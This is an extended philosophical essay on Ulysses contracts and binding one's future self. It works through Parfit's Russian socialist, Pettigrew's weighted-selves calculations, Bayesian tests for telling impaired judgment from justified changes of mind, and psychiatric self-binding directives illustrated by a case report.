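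The philosopher Jennifer Radden defended the liberty to revoke decisions about one's own future in *Second Thoughts* (1994). A person reviews her aims throughout her life, and if she could sign that power away, a decision made at thirty could govern her at fifty against her considered view. This argument does not depend on her later thoughts being better. American courts show some sympathy for such a liberty in intimate matters. *Binding Future Selves* cites *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts refused to enforce an agreement over frozen embryos that would have made a man a father against his will. The article argues against giving priority to the later self, partly because planning one's future is part of what makes a life one's own.

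The waiver argument also has trouble justifying what the staff do. They hold P on Thursday, when he is objecting, and if he has capacity, they are overriding a competent adult for his own good. *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003) reports that the contracts have faced this complaint since they were first proposed. Defenders of the waiver argument can reply that holding P is not paternalism, because he chose it, but *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* maintains that "self-paternalism" is still paternalism.

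Another difficulty is that the waiver argument would apply even when no lapse of judgment is foreseen. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* discusses a proposal, which its supporters call a Ulysses contract, to have people who receive animal organs give consent to infection control that they can't later withdraw. The article replies that the usual justification for self-binding is missing because the recipients expect no period of impaired judgment. There may be good public-health reasons for monitoring them, but those reasons concern other people. The missing lapse matters only if a waiver isn't enough by itself to justify binding the recipients.

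### Values the person still has

Franklin-Hall holds that the foreseen lapse is essential, because the earlier will has authority only where it expresses values still attributable to the person better than the later will does. The directive then counts because it better expresses the values of the man who is refusing, not because it came first or because he signed away a right. As stated, a valid Ulysses contract must meet this condition, but the person must also have made the agreement. The condition therefore does not allow outsiders to force people to live up to their values whenever they fall short.

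If P still cares about his children's trust and his home, and mania has only kept him from seeing what his refusal will do to them, the directive expresses his values better than the refusal does. Staff may then hold him to it, and on this reasoning they might do so even if he could pass a capacity test. But if he has come to think that his quiet, medicated life was a mistake, and can say why, the directive has lost its authority, even if he shows every sign on his list.

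Much depends on when a value is still "attributable" to someone who no longer acts on it. In his article on dementia in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Franklin-Hall considers Ms. Bell, who used to care deeply about keeping heirlooms in the family and now joyfully gives them away to neighbours. His test is whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she has revised her view and is answerable for the change. If she can't, the old value remains hers, as her last authentic verdict on the matter, even though she still values simpler things.

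P also gives his possessions away when he is manic, and the same question applies to him. Franklin-Hall wrote the test for questions about well-being and expressly set aside a person's sovereignty over her own life. The test can therefore help show that losing the flat is bad for P, but not that anyone may use force to prevent it.

Research on brain implants provides a case in which the principle should forbid enforcing the earlier decision. A participant agrees before surgery that doctors will remove the device when the trial ends, then lives with it and wants to keep it. *Consent in flux* argues that nobody should presume her less autonomous merely because her preferences changed after the device became part of her life. If she has capacity, a preference informed by experience ordinarily deserves substantial weight, and her earlier agreement should not automatically override it. A simple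 waiver would bind her, but Franklin-Hall's condition would do so only if her first decision still expressed her values better than her second. She made the second knowing something about living with the device that she didn't know when she signed.

### Who can say which self is the real one?

Anyone applying Franklin-Hall's condition has to judge which of two conflicting wills better expresses a person's values. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* doubts that carers can do this with enough certainty to justify locking anyone up. It argues that defenders of the contracts can't simply assume that the signed wish is the authentic one, because that is what they need to prove. Destructive wishes can be as authentic as prudent ones, it says, and observers tend to call a wish inauthentic because they dislike its consequences.

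Gergel and Owen reply that the values P holds when well recur across his life and that mania interrupts them. They draw on the philosopher John Davis's proposal to give priority to the wishes that dominate over time. This suits P, whose episodes last a few months. But if dominance simply meant lasting longer, the proposal would awkwardly favor the manic wishes of someone who was manic for eight months of every year.

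Schelling reports in a footnote that Elster suggested another mark of the authentic self. Usually one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which is absorbed in the present episode, and Elster took this as a reason to call the planner authentic. Manic P, who lets strangers into his flat and challenges crack dealers, is plainly not the planner. But Schelling's lecture also mentions girls with anorexia who have trained themselves to control their food by vomiting. A girl like that may plan carefully against her own hunger, and few people would side with the self that plans.

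Schelling himself doubted that there was a fact for an outsider to find. Weighing Ahab's hour of agony against the rest of his life seemed to him as hard as weighing one man's pain against another man's survival, a comparison that many economists think has no answer. He concluded that he was "taking sides" in wanting the sailors to hold Ahab down, and noticed how easy this was for someone who was not about to be burned. He found the same bias in his views about getting up in the morning, because he wrote only when he was awake and the self that preferred to stay in bed had no say. Bystanders also have their own stakes. Whichever P is the real one, his family and neighbours would have an easier month if he were in hospital.

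P can compare the two sides better than Schelling can, because he has been both well and manic many times and remembers being manic. He makes the same request after each episode. That is a good reason to believe the directive, although he is always well when he writes it.

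## What if it is my values that change, not my judgment?

When P's mania passes, he agrees with the directive he signed. But a person might also expect her values to change permanently, so that in twenty years she will care about different things and go on caring about them until she dies, without ever reasoning badly. It is much less clear that she may bind herself against that kind of change.

In the best-known case, from *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he changes his mind and begs her to agree. He tells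 her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. He does eventually lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells the story and calls the couple Pyotr and Anna.

### Four reasons to ask for release

Anna's answer should depend on why Pyotr is asking, and there are at least four possibilities.

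He may be reasoning badly. Suppose he has a fever and believes that the peasants are plotting to kill him. He still wants what he wanted as a young man, and Anna protects that goal by refusing to act on his delusion.

Suppose Pyotr has lost heavily at cards and is tempted to sell the land to a buyer waiting in the next room with cash. Last week he thought the peasants should have it, and next week he will think so again. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, suggests that people readily side with the earlier preference in such cases because the change lasts only as long as the situation does. Whether the cause is fever or card debts, Pyotr himself will soon be glad that Anna refused.

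He may have learned something, for example that the peasants would take on the estate's mortgage along with the land and that the bank would evict them within a year. He would then be as much a socialist as ever, and Anna would defeat the document's purpose by holding him to it. This kind of reversal is also harder to foresee, because nobody can know today what he will choose in light of facts he has yet to discover. He knows only that he may discover some, which is a reason to keep his options open.

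Or his values may have changed. Pyotr is healthy and sober, and there is no mortgage. He has come to believe that an estate should stay in the family, and he will probably believe it for the rest of his life. This is a pure example of the preference change on Elster's list in *Ulysses Revisited*. Eleven-year-old Mark had no objection to becoming a boy who likes girls, but young Pyotr thinks his own change would be for the worse. The older Pyotr will disagree.

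### A promise to an earlier self

Parfit accepted that the person who receives a promise can normally waive it. He made an exception for people whose judgment is clouded by addiction, extreme stress or pain, or a temptation like the one Odysseus faced. Anna can't use that exception, because nothing clouds Pyotr's judgment. If she is still bound, Parfit reasoned, it must be because the man asking her to break the promise is not the man she made it to. She is then like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children, because nobody is left who could release her.

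This reading relies on Parfit's view of personal identity. He held that a person's survival over time consists in bodily continuity and in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. He thought that only the psychological connections matter morally, and that they can be strong or weak. He compared a person to a nation, arguing that once historians know how far the English people and their political system continued after the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact to discover about whether the old nation survived. When the connections within a life are weak, it may be more accurate to describe the person as successive selves. Parfit claimed only that this view makes Anna's attitude more plausible.

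*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) uses Parfit's own principles to argue against the example. Parfit also thought that someone who makes a promise can plausibly bind only his present self. If the older Pyotr is a different self, the estate is his inheritance, and the young man had no right to sign it away. Supposing that the young man already owned the land wouldn't help, because he could then give it to the peasants and would need no promise from Anna.

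Anna is also about twenty years older than the woman who made the promise, so on Parfit's principles she may not be bound by it either. If she has changed too little to escape the promise, Pyotr may also have changed too little to lose his say over it. He has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and traits of character, so Beck thinks he keeps some entitlement to release her. Beck also draws the absurd conclusion that Pyotr's change of ideals makes Anna his widow, and so no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

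Parfit's defender could reply that losing one's central ideals breaks more connections than merely growing older does, and that Anna hasn't lost hers. But on this view, a person's values determine which self he is. If mania changes what P values, as Gergel and Owen report, his doctors would be treating one self on the instructions of another. A theory that splits Pyotr in two to keep the promise binding therefore also weakens the more ordinary case for holding P to his directive.

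### Korsgaard's objection

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysics of personal identity. She starts from the fact that each of us has only one body to act with, so we have to settle our conflicting motives somehow. Most of what matters to us, such as a career or a friendship, also takes years, and to pursue it now we must already identify with the person who will carry it on. Korsgaard therefore doubts that there is a merely present self with its own interests to defend against later selves.

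On this view, Pyotr is wrong to treat his future agency as an obstacle. He predicts his choices in middle age as he might predict bad weather, and recruits Anna to get around them. But those choices will be as much his own as the one he is making now. If he has good reasons for being a socialist, he should try to keep them in mind instead of arranging for his later opinion not to matter.

In Pettigrew's version, Pyotr can fairly reply that he has watched many young socialists become bourgeois, and that some of them presumably also meant to keep their ideals. If he ignored this evidence, he would be like the naive planner who always expects to wait for the larger reward. He can take the forecast seriously and still try to keep his ideals.

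Korsgaard's theory doesn't protect every later decision, either. She holds that someone can change drastically and remain the same agent if the change comes from her own actions, or from reactions for which she is responsible. A change that wholly external forces impose on her does not preserve her identity. Mania looks more like the second kind of change, so P may be able to bind himself without disowning any choice of his own. Whether Pyotr can release Anna depends on how he lost his ideals. If he ran the estate for ten years, studied its accounts and changed his mind, the change is his own and he can release her. If he absorbed the opinions of the landowners he dined with, it is harder to say. Korsgaard admits in a note that such cases are difficult, and mentions people who change drastically after a tragedy.

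*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) argues instead that a person who commits herself aims at unity with the perspective she will have after the action, not with the self who acts. This fits temptation well, because the gambler who leaves the card table early will approve of that choice in the morning. Pyotr can't expect such approval, because at sixty he will still think the land should have stayed in the family.

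### How much should future values count?

*Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. This standard is hard to apply when those desires conflict. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a reason someone will have later can already be a reason for her to prepare. If she will need Italian in Rome next month, she has a reason to study it today. By the same argument, if the older Pyotr will have a reason to keep the land, the young man has a reason not to sign it away. But the young man thinks his older self will merely want the land, without having any reason to keep it.

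One response is to deny that the underlying values change. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety, but who may have wanted physical pleasure all along. A similar constant is hard to find in Pyotr's case, or in what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that changes a person's core values. Pettigrew's example is a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He spends his free time with close friends and at an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers that life to being a parent, but he knows that if he adopted, he would prefer being a parent. He could ask which set of preferences he would rather have, but his answer would probably change as well.

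Suppose that before adopting a child, the man makes his friends promise to bring him to the club every week, whatever he says later. Few people would think they should drag him away from the child when it is sick. Yet this promise has much the same structure as Anna's. He foresaw a lasting change in his values and asked other people to hold him to the old ones.

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group of selves and gives each of them a say. When someone decides, he should use a weighted average of the values that his past, present and future selves place on each outcome. A simplified version leaves out past selves. If *w* is the weight of the later self, an option is worth

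(1 − *w*) × its value to the present self + *w* × its value to the later self.

Suppose the young Pyotr values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 4, while the older Pyotr values giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 12.

| | Young Pyotr | Older Pyotr | Average if *w* = 0.5 | Average if *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Keep it | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

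If he gives both selves equal weight, he should leave himself free to keep the land. If he gives his later self only a quarter of the weight, he should bind himself. The choice depends on the later self's weight, *w*, and changes at *w* = 0.375.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) denied that a rational person must care equally about every part of his future. Someone facing a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years may rationally care less about the later one, because he has much weaker psychological connections to the person who will suffer it. This view challenges the use of equal weights, even though they look impartial.

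Pettigrew has another objection to equal weights. He gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. He suggests that conservation work is worth 6 to her past, present and future selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves but 18 to her future self, because police training would teach her to value conformity. With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3, so she should join the police. By the same reasoning, a person in an oppressive society might do better to learn to like the oppression than to fight it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He proposes giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to those of the self who is deciding. Aneri should then join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

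Weighting later selves by their closeness to the present one also helps when a later self has extreme desires. If the older Pyotr valued keeping the land at 40 instead of 12, keeping it would win by 13 to 8 with *w* at 0.25. Pettigrew thinks that more extreme values should count for less because they are further from the present ones. The weight has to shrink quickly enough to offset the stronger desire, and in this example *w* would have to fall below about 0.14 before Pyotr should bind himself.

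Pyotr may not have the numbers this calculation needs. Paul objects that people often can't know how much they will value a life they have never lived. The calculation also assumes that a 10 means the same to both selves, which Schelling's doubts about comparing Ahab's two selves call into question. Even with perfect numbers, the result depends on who is calculating. If the older Pyotr gives his younger self a weight of 0.25, giving the land away is worth 4 and keeping it is worth 10, so he should ask for release. Pettigrew accepts that preferences can switch this way and denies that it makes anyone irrational. But Anna then has one sound calculation for binding and another for release, and the theory gives her no way to choose between them.

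### Corruption or growth?

In Parfit's 1973 version, the young man asks Anna to regard the older man as only "his later self". In the 1984 version, which Beck quotes, the phrase is "his corrupted later self". The word "corrupted" makes it easier to side with the young man, but the older man could just as well say that he has grown up.

Reversing the story shows how much readers' judgments of it depend on sympathy with socialism. Suppose a young aristocrat believes he has a duty to keep the estate intact. He fears he will become a socialist, so he makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. At forty-five he has met the peasants, is ashamed of his wealth and begs her to release him. Many readers who want Anna to keep her promise would want this wife to break hers.

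A fair test of corruption should therefore not assume that the earlier values are right. The later self's approval can't be the test, because the change may have produced it, just as a drug may make a patient thankful. Pettigrew reports that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the same problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. The earlier self's disapproval can't be the test either, because it comes from the values in dispute.

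Korsgaard's question about authorship is more promising, since it concerns how the values changed and not which way. A landowner who drifts into his neighbours' opinions has less claim to them as his own than one who has thought them through. But young Pyotr may have picked up his socialism from his university friends in the same way, in which case the test counts against both sets of values. Pyotr's new values would also let him keep a fortune, which is a reason to check his thinking for self-deception. If Anna found any, his case would be one of impaired reasoning after all.

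If the change passes all these tests, anyone who still calls it corruption has to argue that the earlier values were better. Perhaps they were, and Anna should refuse because the peasants ought to have the land. But then what Pyotr wanted at twenty-five adds little to the case for refusing, and by the same argument the wife in the reversed story should break her promise.

### When the binder can't tell which change is coming

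Most people who bind themselves know that they will probably want to be released, but not why. The less sure they are that a lapse in judgment will be the cause, the weaker their case for telling an enforcer to ignore everything they say. An order to refuse every request protects Pyotr from the fever and the card debts, but it also stops him from acting on what he learns about the mortgage. He would do better to tell Anna which lapses he fears and what the gift is for, so that she can compare them with the reason he gives later.

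He could also limit how long the promise lasts. Fevers and temptations usually pass, but a real change of values tends to last. A promise that expired after a few months would protect him during most lapses and would only delay him from acting on a lasting change of mind. This suits someone who would accept his future values if they proved stable, but not young Pyotr, who wants to bind himself against those values precisely because he expects them to last.

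Pyotr might do better to make his promise to the peasants instead of asking Anna for one. Only they could then release him from it. They would have good reason to let him cancel the gift if the mortgage would ruin them, but not if he had merely grown fond of the land. Anna would no longer have to decide whether to obey the young Pyotr or the older one. This works only if someone else wants what the young Pyotr wanted, and a person who binds himself only for his own good may have nobody like that.

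## How can anyone tell impaired judgment from a justified change of mind?

Before Anna can decide whether to release Pyotr, she has to find out why he is asking. Pelc raises the same problem when he asks his students which Ulysses the shipmates should trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy. Everyone who hears the Sirens wants to stay, so the crew should trust the Ulysses who gave the orders before the song began. Most enforcers know much less. They think the binder is probably impaired, and they have to decide how much weight to give his reason for wanting release.

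### Why the binder can't just check his own thinking

Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes several ways a strong desire can defeat a resolution. It can make a person do what she still believes is a mistake, or act so fast that she never asks whether it is one. It can also corrupt her judgment, so that she does what she now thinks best, though she wouldn't have thought so in a calmer moment. A person who acts against her own opinion can at least report that she is doing so, but a person whose judgment has been corrupted looks inward and finds a sincere opinion and reasons for it.

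Holton later called this change "judgment shift". Metapsychology's review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* explains it using a study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, who tempted children to take a sweet immediately instead of waiting for one they liked better. When the children thought the two sweets were close in value, strong temptation tended to lower their opinion of the better one. Holton notes that when waiting brought a much larger reward, thinking about that reward seemed to strengthen people's resolve. Judgment shift is therefore a particular danger in close decisions, where a small but genuine reason could also change someone's mind.

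Holton thinks that addicts, by contrast, often break their resolutions while still believing they should keep them, according to the review of the same book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An enforcer may therefore learn more by asking an addict whether she ought to have the drug than by asking a dieter about a slice of cake.

Holton compares suspending a resolution under temptation to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel how strong the water is. But he thinks someone who becomes convinced that her resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness of will, provided that the conviction is not a rationalization triggered by the desire she was resisting.

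She can't easily check that condition herself. Schelling's smoker may have read sound research showing that cigarettes won't harm him, or he may have believed a poor article because he wanted a cigarette, and he could feel equally convinced either way. An enforcer who doesn't want a cigarette can judge the article with less risk of believing it for that reason.

### Should people trust what they expect to believe later?

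People usually have good reason to defer to their later opinions, because they will know more by then. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this into a principle, Reflection, in 1984. If *P* is a person's present probability and *p*ₜ is her probability at a later time *t*, then

*P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

If someone supposes that she will think rain 80 percent likely tomorrow morning, she should, under that supposition, think it 80 percent likely now. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain at 6 p.m., even though, by the forecaster's own method, any possible overnight data would bring the figure below 20 percent by 8 a.m. The forecaster should have announced a lower figure at 6 p.m.

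Ulysses seems to be an exception. He believes that steering for the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects that once he hears the song, he will believe that doing so would bring peace and happiness. If he deferred to that later opinion, he would have no reason to ask for ropes. David Christensen's counterexample, described in *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009), is even plainer. It involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who knows she will take LSQ tonight shouldn't start believing now that she can fly.

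Van Fraassen replies that the person may become so disabled that she no longer has opinions, in which case what she says will be like talking in her sleep. Otherwise she will still be in control, and her integrity as a thinker commits her to changing her mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. She then learns that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should answer that she has had fair warning and will take care.

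But many people who want a Ulysses contract have already tried taking care. Van Fraassen also admits that troublesome cases exist between full control and none, such as a diner who talks confidently about driving home after a bottle or two of Bordeaux. P, when manic, also falls somewhere in that range, since he still has opinions but they are a poor guide to whether he is well.

Briggs keeps Reflection for people who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. Everyone else should apply a discount:

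*P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*,

where *D* is the amount by which the person expects *r* to exceed what her evidence will support. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. He is so eloquent that he will make you completely certain of whatever he reports. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and half his guesses will be right. His report is therefore 95 percent likely to be correct, so *D* is 0.05. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the discount cancels all the confidence that the drug adds.

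Briggs also argues that a person can coherently expect to reason badly, so Ulysses can foresee his lapse without already being irrational. Foreseeing a *justified* change of mind is different. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. If she expects sound evidence to change her mind, she should be less confident now, and she should not bind herself to the discovery.

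### The opposite danger

A person who distrusts her later judgment may go too far and decide to ignore all contrary evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed in a 1972 lecture how reasonable this can seem, and Gilbert Harman published a well-known version of the puzzle the following year. Kripke's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I know that something is true.
2. Any evidence against a truth is misleading.
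3. So I know that any evidence against this belief is misleading.
4. Above all, I want to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So I should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence me.

Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, describes a man who knows that he left a copy of Hume's *Treatise* on his desk. By this argument, he should ignore a colleague who says the desk is empty. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. In Beddor's version of the reply, the man starts out 96 percent confident and needs to be 95 percent confident to know where the book is. If his colleague's words push his confidence below 95 percent, he no longer knows that the book is on the desk, so he no longer knows that she is misleading him.

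Kripke pointed out that this doesn't explain what is wrong with making the resolution beforehand, while the man still knows. Beddor answers that people can't rationally intend to do something they can foresee will be irrational. He takes this from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, so there is no longer any reason to drink. But Beddor allows that hiring someone to force you to drink is importantly different from merely intending to drink. A Ulysses contract also gives the decision to someone else, so his objection to mere intentions doesn't rule it out.

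*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) takes a more permissive view, arguing that people who care above all about keeping true beliefs may ignore evidence against what they really know. Kripke himself granted that dogmatism is sometimes rational. But someone who is confidently mistaken will think this permission applies to them too.

Ulysses has a better reason for his order than the dogmatist has for ignoring evidence. The dogmatist thinks the evidence must be misleading, whereas Ulysses expects to judge evidence badly while he can hear the song. This justifies the crew in discounting his opinion, but it gives them no reason to ignore a reef that the helmsman can see for himself, since they can avoid it without trusting Ulysses's judgment.

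### How much is a reason worth?

A binder's claim that new facts changed their mind, however sincere, does not help an enforcer judge impairment if impaired and unimpaired binders are equally likely to make it. Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the binder is impaired. In a hundred such cases, 70 binders would be impaired and 30 would not. If 90 percent of each group say that new facts changed their minds, 63 impaired binders and 27 unimpaired ones make the claim. The chance of impairment among them is 63/90, which is still 0.7.

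An outside check can do better. Suppose it confirms a real, unforeseen fact for 20 percent of impaired people and 80 percent of unimpaired people.

| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Chance of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All binders | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Say that new facts moved them | 63 | 27 | 0.70 |
| Check confirms a new fact | 14 | 24 | 0.37 |
| Check confirms no new fact | 56 | 6 | 0.90 |

The result depends heavily on how likely the enforcer thought impairment was at the start. If she had started at 0.95, a confirmation would only have lowered her estimate to about 0.83. Ulysses's crew start out almost certain that his judgment will be impaired, because they know what the song does to people, so one good reason shouldn't persuade the crew to untie him.

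To decide whether to release someone, the enforcer also has to compare the harm of releasing an impaired person with the harm of holding an unimpaired one. At a figure of 0.37, or 14 impaired people for every 24 unimpaired, release does less harm on average only if wrongly releasing someone is less than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly holding someone. If it is ten times as bad, the enforcer should keep holding the person.

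The 14 impaired people in the table have also found real facts. An enforcer can sometimes act on what a binder has noticed without giving him what he asks for. Ulysses could be completely under the Sirens' spell and still be right about a reef, in which case the crew should steer around it and leave him tied up.

### Five tests

An enforcer can begin by asking whether the binder foresaw her current reason for backing out when she made the commitment. If she did, and bound herself anyway, she presumably decided that it wasn't good enough. This deals with P's claim that he feels well and with Rachel's complaint that running hurts. It doesn't help with new excuses that nobody foresaw, which a tempted person can invent.

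It can also be too strict. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. He expected to be thirsty, but after one day the thirst is far worse than he imagined. Holton would call continuing stubborn, not strong-willed. The man foresaw the reason for stopping but not how strong it would be.

Another test is whether the evidence has changed or only the circumstances. We can ask the woman who planned to wait for 15 but takes 10 on day 10 what she knows now that she didn't know on day 0, and the answer is nothing. But a change of circumstances can also justify a change of mind, as when a runner stops because of a twisted ankle.

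A person can also have new evidence and still judge badly. On one of Briggs's readings, LSQ plants false beliefs that would, if true, justify believing that one can fly. Persi's listener has real evidence and gives it too much weight. A tempted person may look only for facts that favour release, and an outside check may confirm every fact she finds.

One test is to wait and see whether the new view lasts. This can identify most cravings, and even mania if the enforcer can wait for months. It fails when the impairment also lasts, as the scientist's dietary deficiency would. The person may also need to get away from the cause before the test can work, since Ulysses would presumably have wanted to stay for as long as he could hear the song. Some decisions are too urgent for this test, such as whether to change course when a captain believes there is a reef ahead.

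The enforcer could instead ask someone unaffected whether she agrees with the binder's new view. She may be able to weigh the evidence without the foreseen distortion, but she may not have all of it. Only the thirsty man knows how his thirst feels, and a healthy adviser may know nothing about living with a brain implant. Her agreement may also reflect her values. A landowner will probably think Pyotr should keep the estate and a socialist that he shouldn't, but neither answer shows whether Pyotr is thinking clearly. A binder as persuasive as Persi might also sway her, so it is safer to show her the facts than to let him plead with her.

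The remaining test is whether the binder would have accepted the same reason earlier. Briggs's condition for trusting a later opinion is similar: the person must respond to the new evidence as she would now, supposing she had it. This test is the most direct check on judgment shift because it shows when a fact has gained weight only since the temptation began. Young Pyotr would have accepted the mortgage as a reason to cancel his gift, but not a fondness for the land.

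Asking whether a person would have accepted her new reasons beforehand can mislead, because her earlier standards may have been worse. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a university where all the professors are voluntarists, who think that people can choose what to believe. She expects to come out believing in God. She might regard this as a corruption of her standards or as an education in a kind of evidence she had been missing. If it is an education, the test counts against an improvement. Someone must also answer on behalf of the earlier self, and a person whose judgment has shifted will answer in her own favour. It helps if, when she signed the contract, she wrote down some reasons she would accept for changing her mind.

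In the table below, each yes favours release.

| Request | Reason unforeseen? | New evidence? | View lasts? | Unaffected person agrees? | Accepted earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manic P says he is well | No | No | No | No | No |
| Schelling's smoker learns he is dying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holton's thirsty man wants water | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Older Pyotr wants to keep the land | No | No | Yes | Depends on whom one asks | No |

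The tests agree on the easier cases, P and the dying smoker. Counting the tests' answers would be misleading for older Pyotr, because three of the tests compare his request with what he knew, expected or valued as a young man. Those three are bound to favour the young man when only values have changed.

A second check as good as the one in the worked example would lower the chance of impairment from 0.37 to about 0.13, but only if the two checks were independent. Two advisers who read the same one-sided file are closer to one check than to two.

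### When the enforcer feels the same pressure

All these tests need someone who can apply them fairly. Suppose the enforcer also wants the commitment to end, so she accepts weak evidence and confirms a new fact for 70 percent of impaired binders and 80 percent of unimpaired ones. After a confirmation, the chance that the binder is impaired is about 0.67, barely below the original 0.7. The enforcer may be sincere, because her own judgment may have shifted too.

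An enforcer can also be too reluctant to accept reasons for a change of mind. If P's exhausted relatives want him in hospital, they may accept a new fact from only 2 percent of impaired people and 8 percent of people who are well. Because they reject nearly everyone's reasons, their rejection of his raises the chance that he is impaired only from 0.7 to about 0.71.

The philosopher Alida Liberman identifies a related problem within a single person. Holton came to describe a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and a second not to let temptation undermine the first. Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. An enforcer helps only if she is less vulnerable to temptation than the binder. Managers at an AI company who have to judge their colleagues' reasons for an early release may be just as vulnerable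 as those colleagues.

Dividing the work between two people can reduce the problem. One listens to the binder and writes down her factual claims. The other, who hasn't heard the plea and gains nothing from either answer, checks them. The binder's own notes can show which reasons she foresaw and which she said she would accept. Clinicians who assess decision-making capacity can examine how a patient uses information without having to agree with the patient's choice.

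Some judgment will still be necessary, because no outsider can measure the man's thirst or decide between Pyotr's two sets of values. Sometimes there is no outsider, because the pressure affects everyone. If everyone on Ulysses's ship could hear the Sirens, the crew would do best to follow orders they had written down before the song began, but those orders wouldn't cover a reef nobody had expected.

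## How do psychiatric self-binding directives work, and who decides that they apply?

In psychiatry, clinicians usually have to judge whether a plea for release comes from the illness. A self-binding directive can list the signs they should look for, but someone still has to decide whether the directive applies.

Two publications from 1982 anticipated much of the later debate. Thomas Szasz, an American psychiatrist and critic of compulsory treatment, proposed a "psychiatric will". Gergel (2022) writes in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* that Szasz meant it mainly for people who wanted to avoid hospital and involuntary treatment, but accepted that people who dreaded psychosis could use one to request such treatment. Rebecca Dresser saw a threat to liberty in what she called the voluntary commitment contract, because if a patient could sign away her right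 to leave, a hospital might hold her while she was still competent.

### One directive, from first draft to revision

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, present what they believe is the first case report of someone making and using a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a widowed mother of two in her fifties, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been hospitalised four times, once involuntarily. She was about to start a new job and feared that another manic episode would make her lose the job. She knew she might refuse admission when unwell, so she joined a project in south-east London that helped patients write crisis plans.

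A facilitator drafted the document with Jessica online. Jessica met her consultant psychiatrist, the facilitator and a relative to complete it, but they noticed that her mood was low. She could still make basic decisions about her care, but she struggled to imagine recovering or to think of different ways a crisis might go. They postponed the meeting until she was better. The consultant then assessed her capacity and recorded the result, and Jessica added a note saying that she had been depressed but was thinking more clearly again.

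She described her signs of mania as spending a lot, not sleeping, having too much energy and inviting "random people" into her life. She wanted to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She named drugs she would probably accept and warned against olanzapine, because it made her gain weight and she tended to stop taking it when manic. Drafting took a facilitator 38 minutes on average, and the meeting with a clinician took 78. Staff uploaded the finished document to her health record in August 2021, with an alert for anyone treating her in a crisis.

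Jessica's document was not legally binding in England. It was an advance statement under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, in which she asked clinicians to use their existing powers under the Mental Health Act 1983. She also described how she thinks, talks and behaves when she has lost capacity, and what might happen if nobody admitted her to hospital.

When Jessica began to relapse, she at first supported the plan and worked with staff on it. As her mania worsened, she told them to disregard the document because she had written it while depressed. That was partly true, and a clinician with no other information might have believed her. But the file contained her note about recovering, the consultant's assessment and her description of what mania did to her. The psychiatrist who used the document in the crisis thought she was too unwell to engage fully with the document.

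Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, had to agree that detaining her was necessary and lawful. They could use her request as evidence but did not have to follow it. The ordinary rules also governed how long she could be held. Under the section that P wants his doctors to use, the first period of detention can last up to six months, though the treating clinician or a tribunal can end it sooner. Gergel and Owen would let patients suggest a duration, a second choice of treatment and signs that they have regained capacity. These suggestions would guide clinicians and tribunals without binding them.

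Jessica reviewed the document almost a year after her detention. She kept the self-binding part, updated her contacts and asked that police attend a future assessment only if necessary, because the last one had frightened her. She could also have withdrawn the entire document while she was well.

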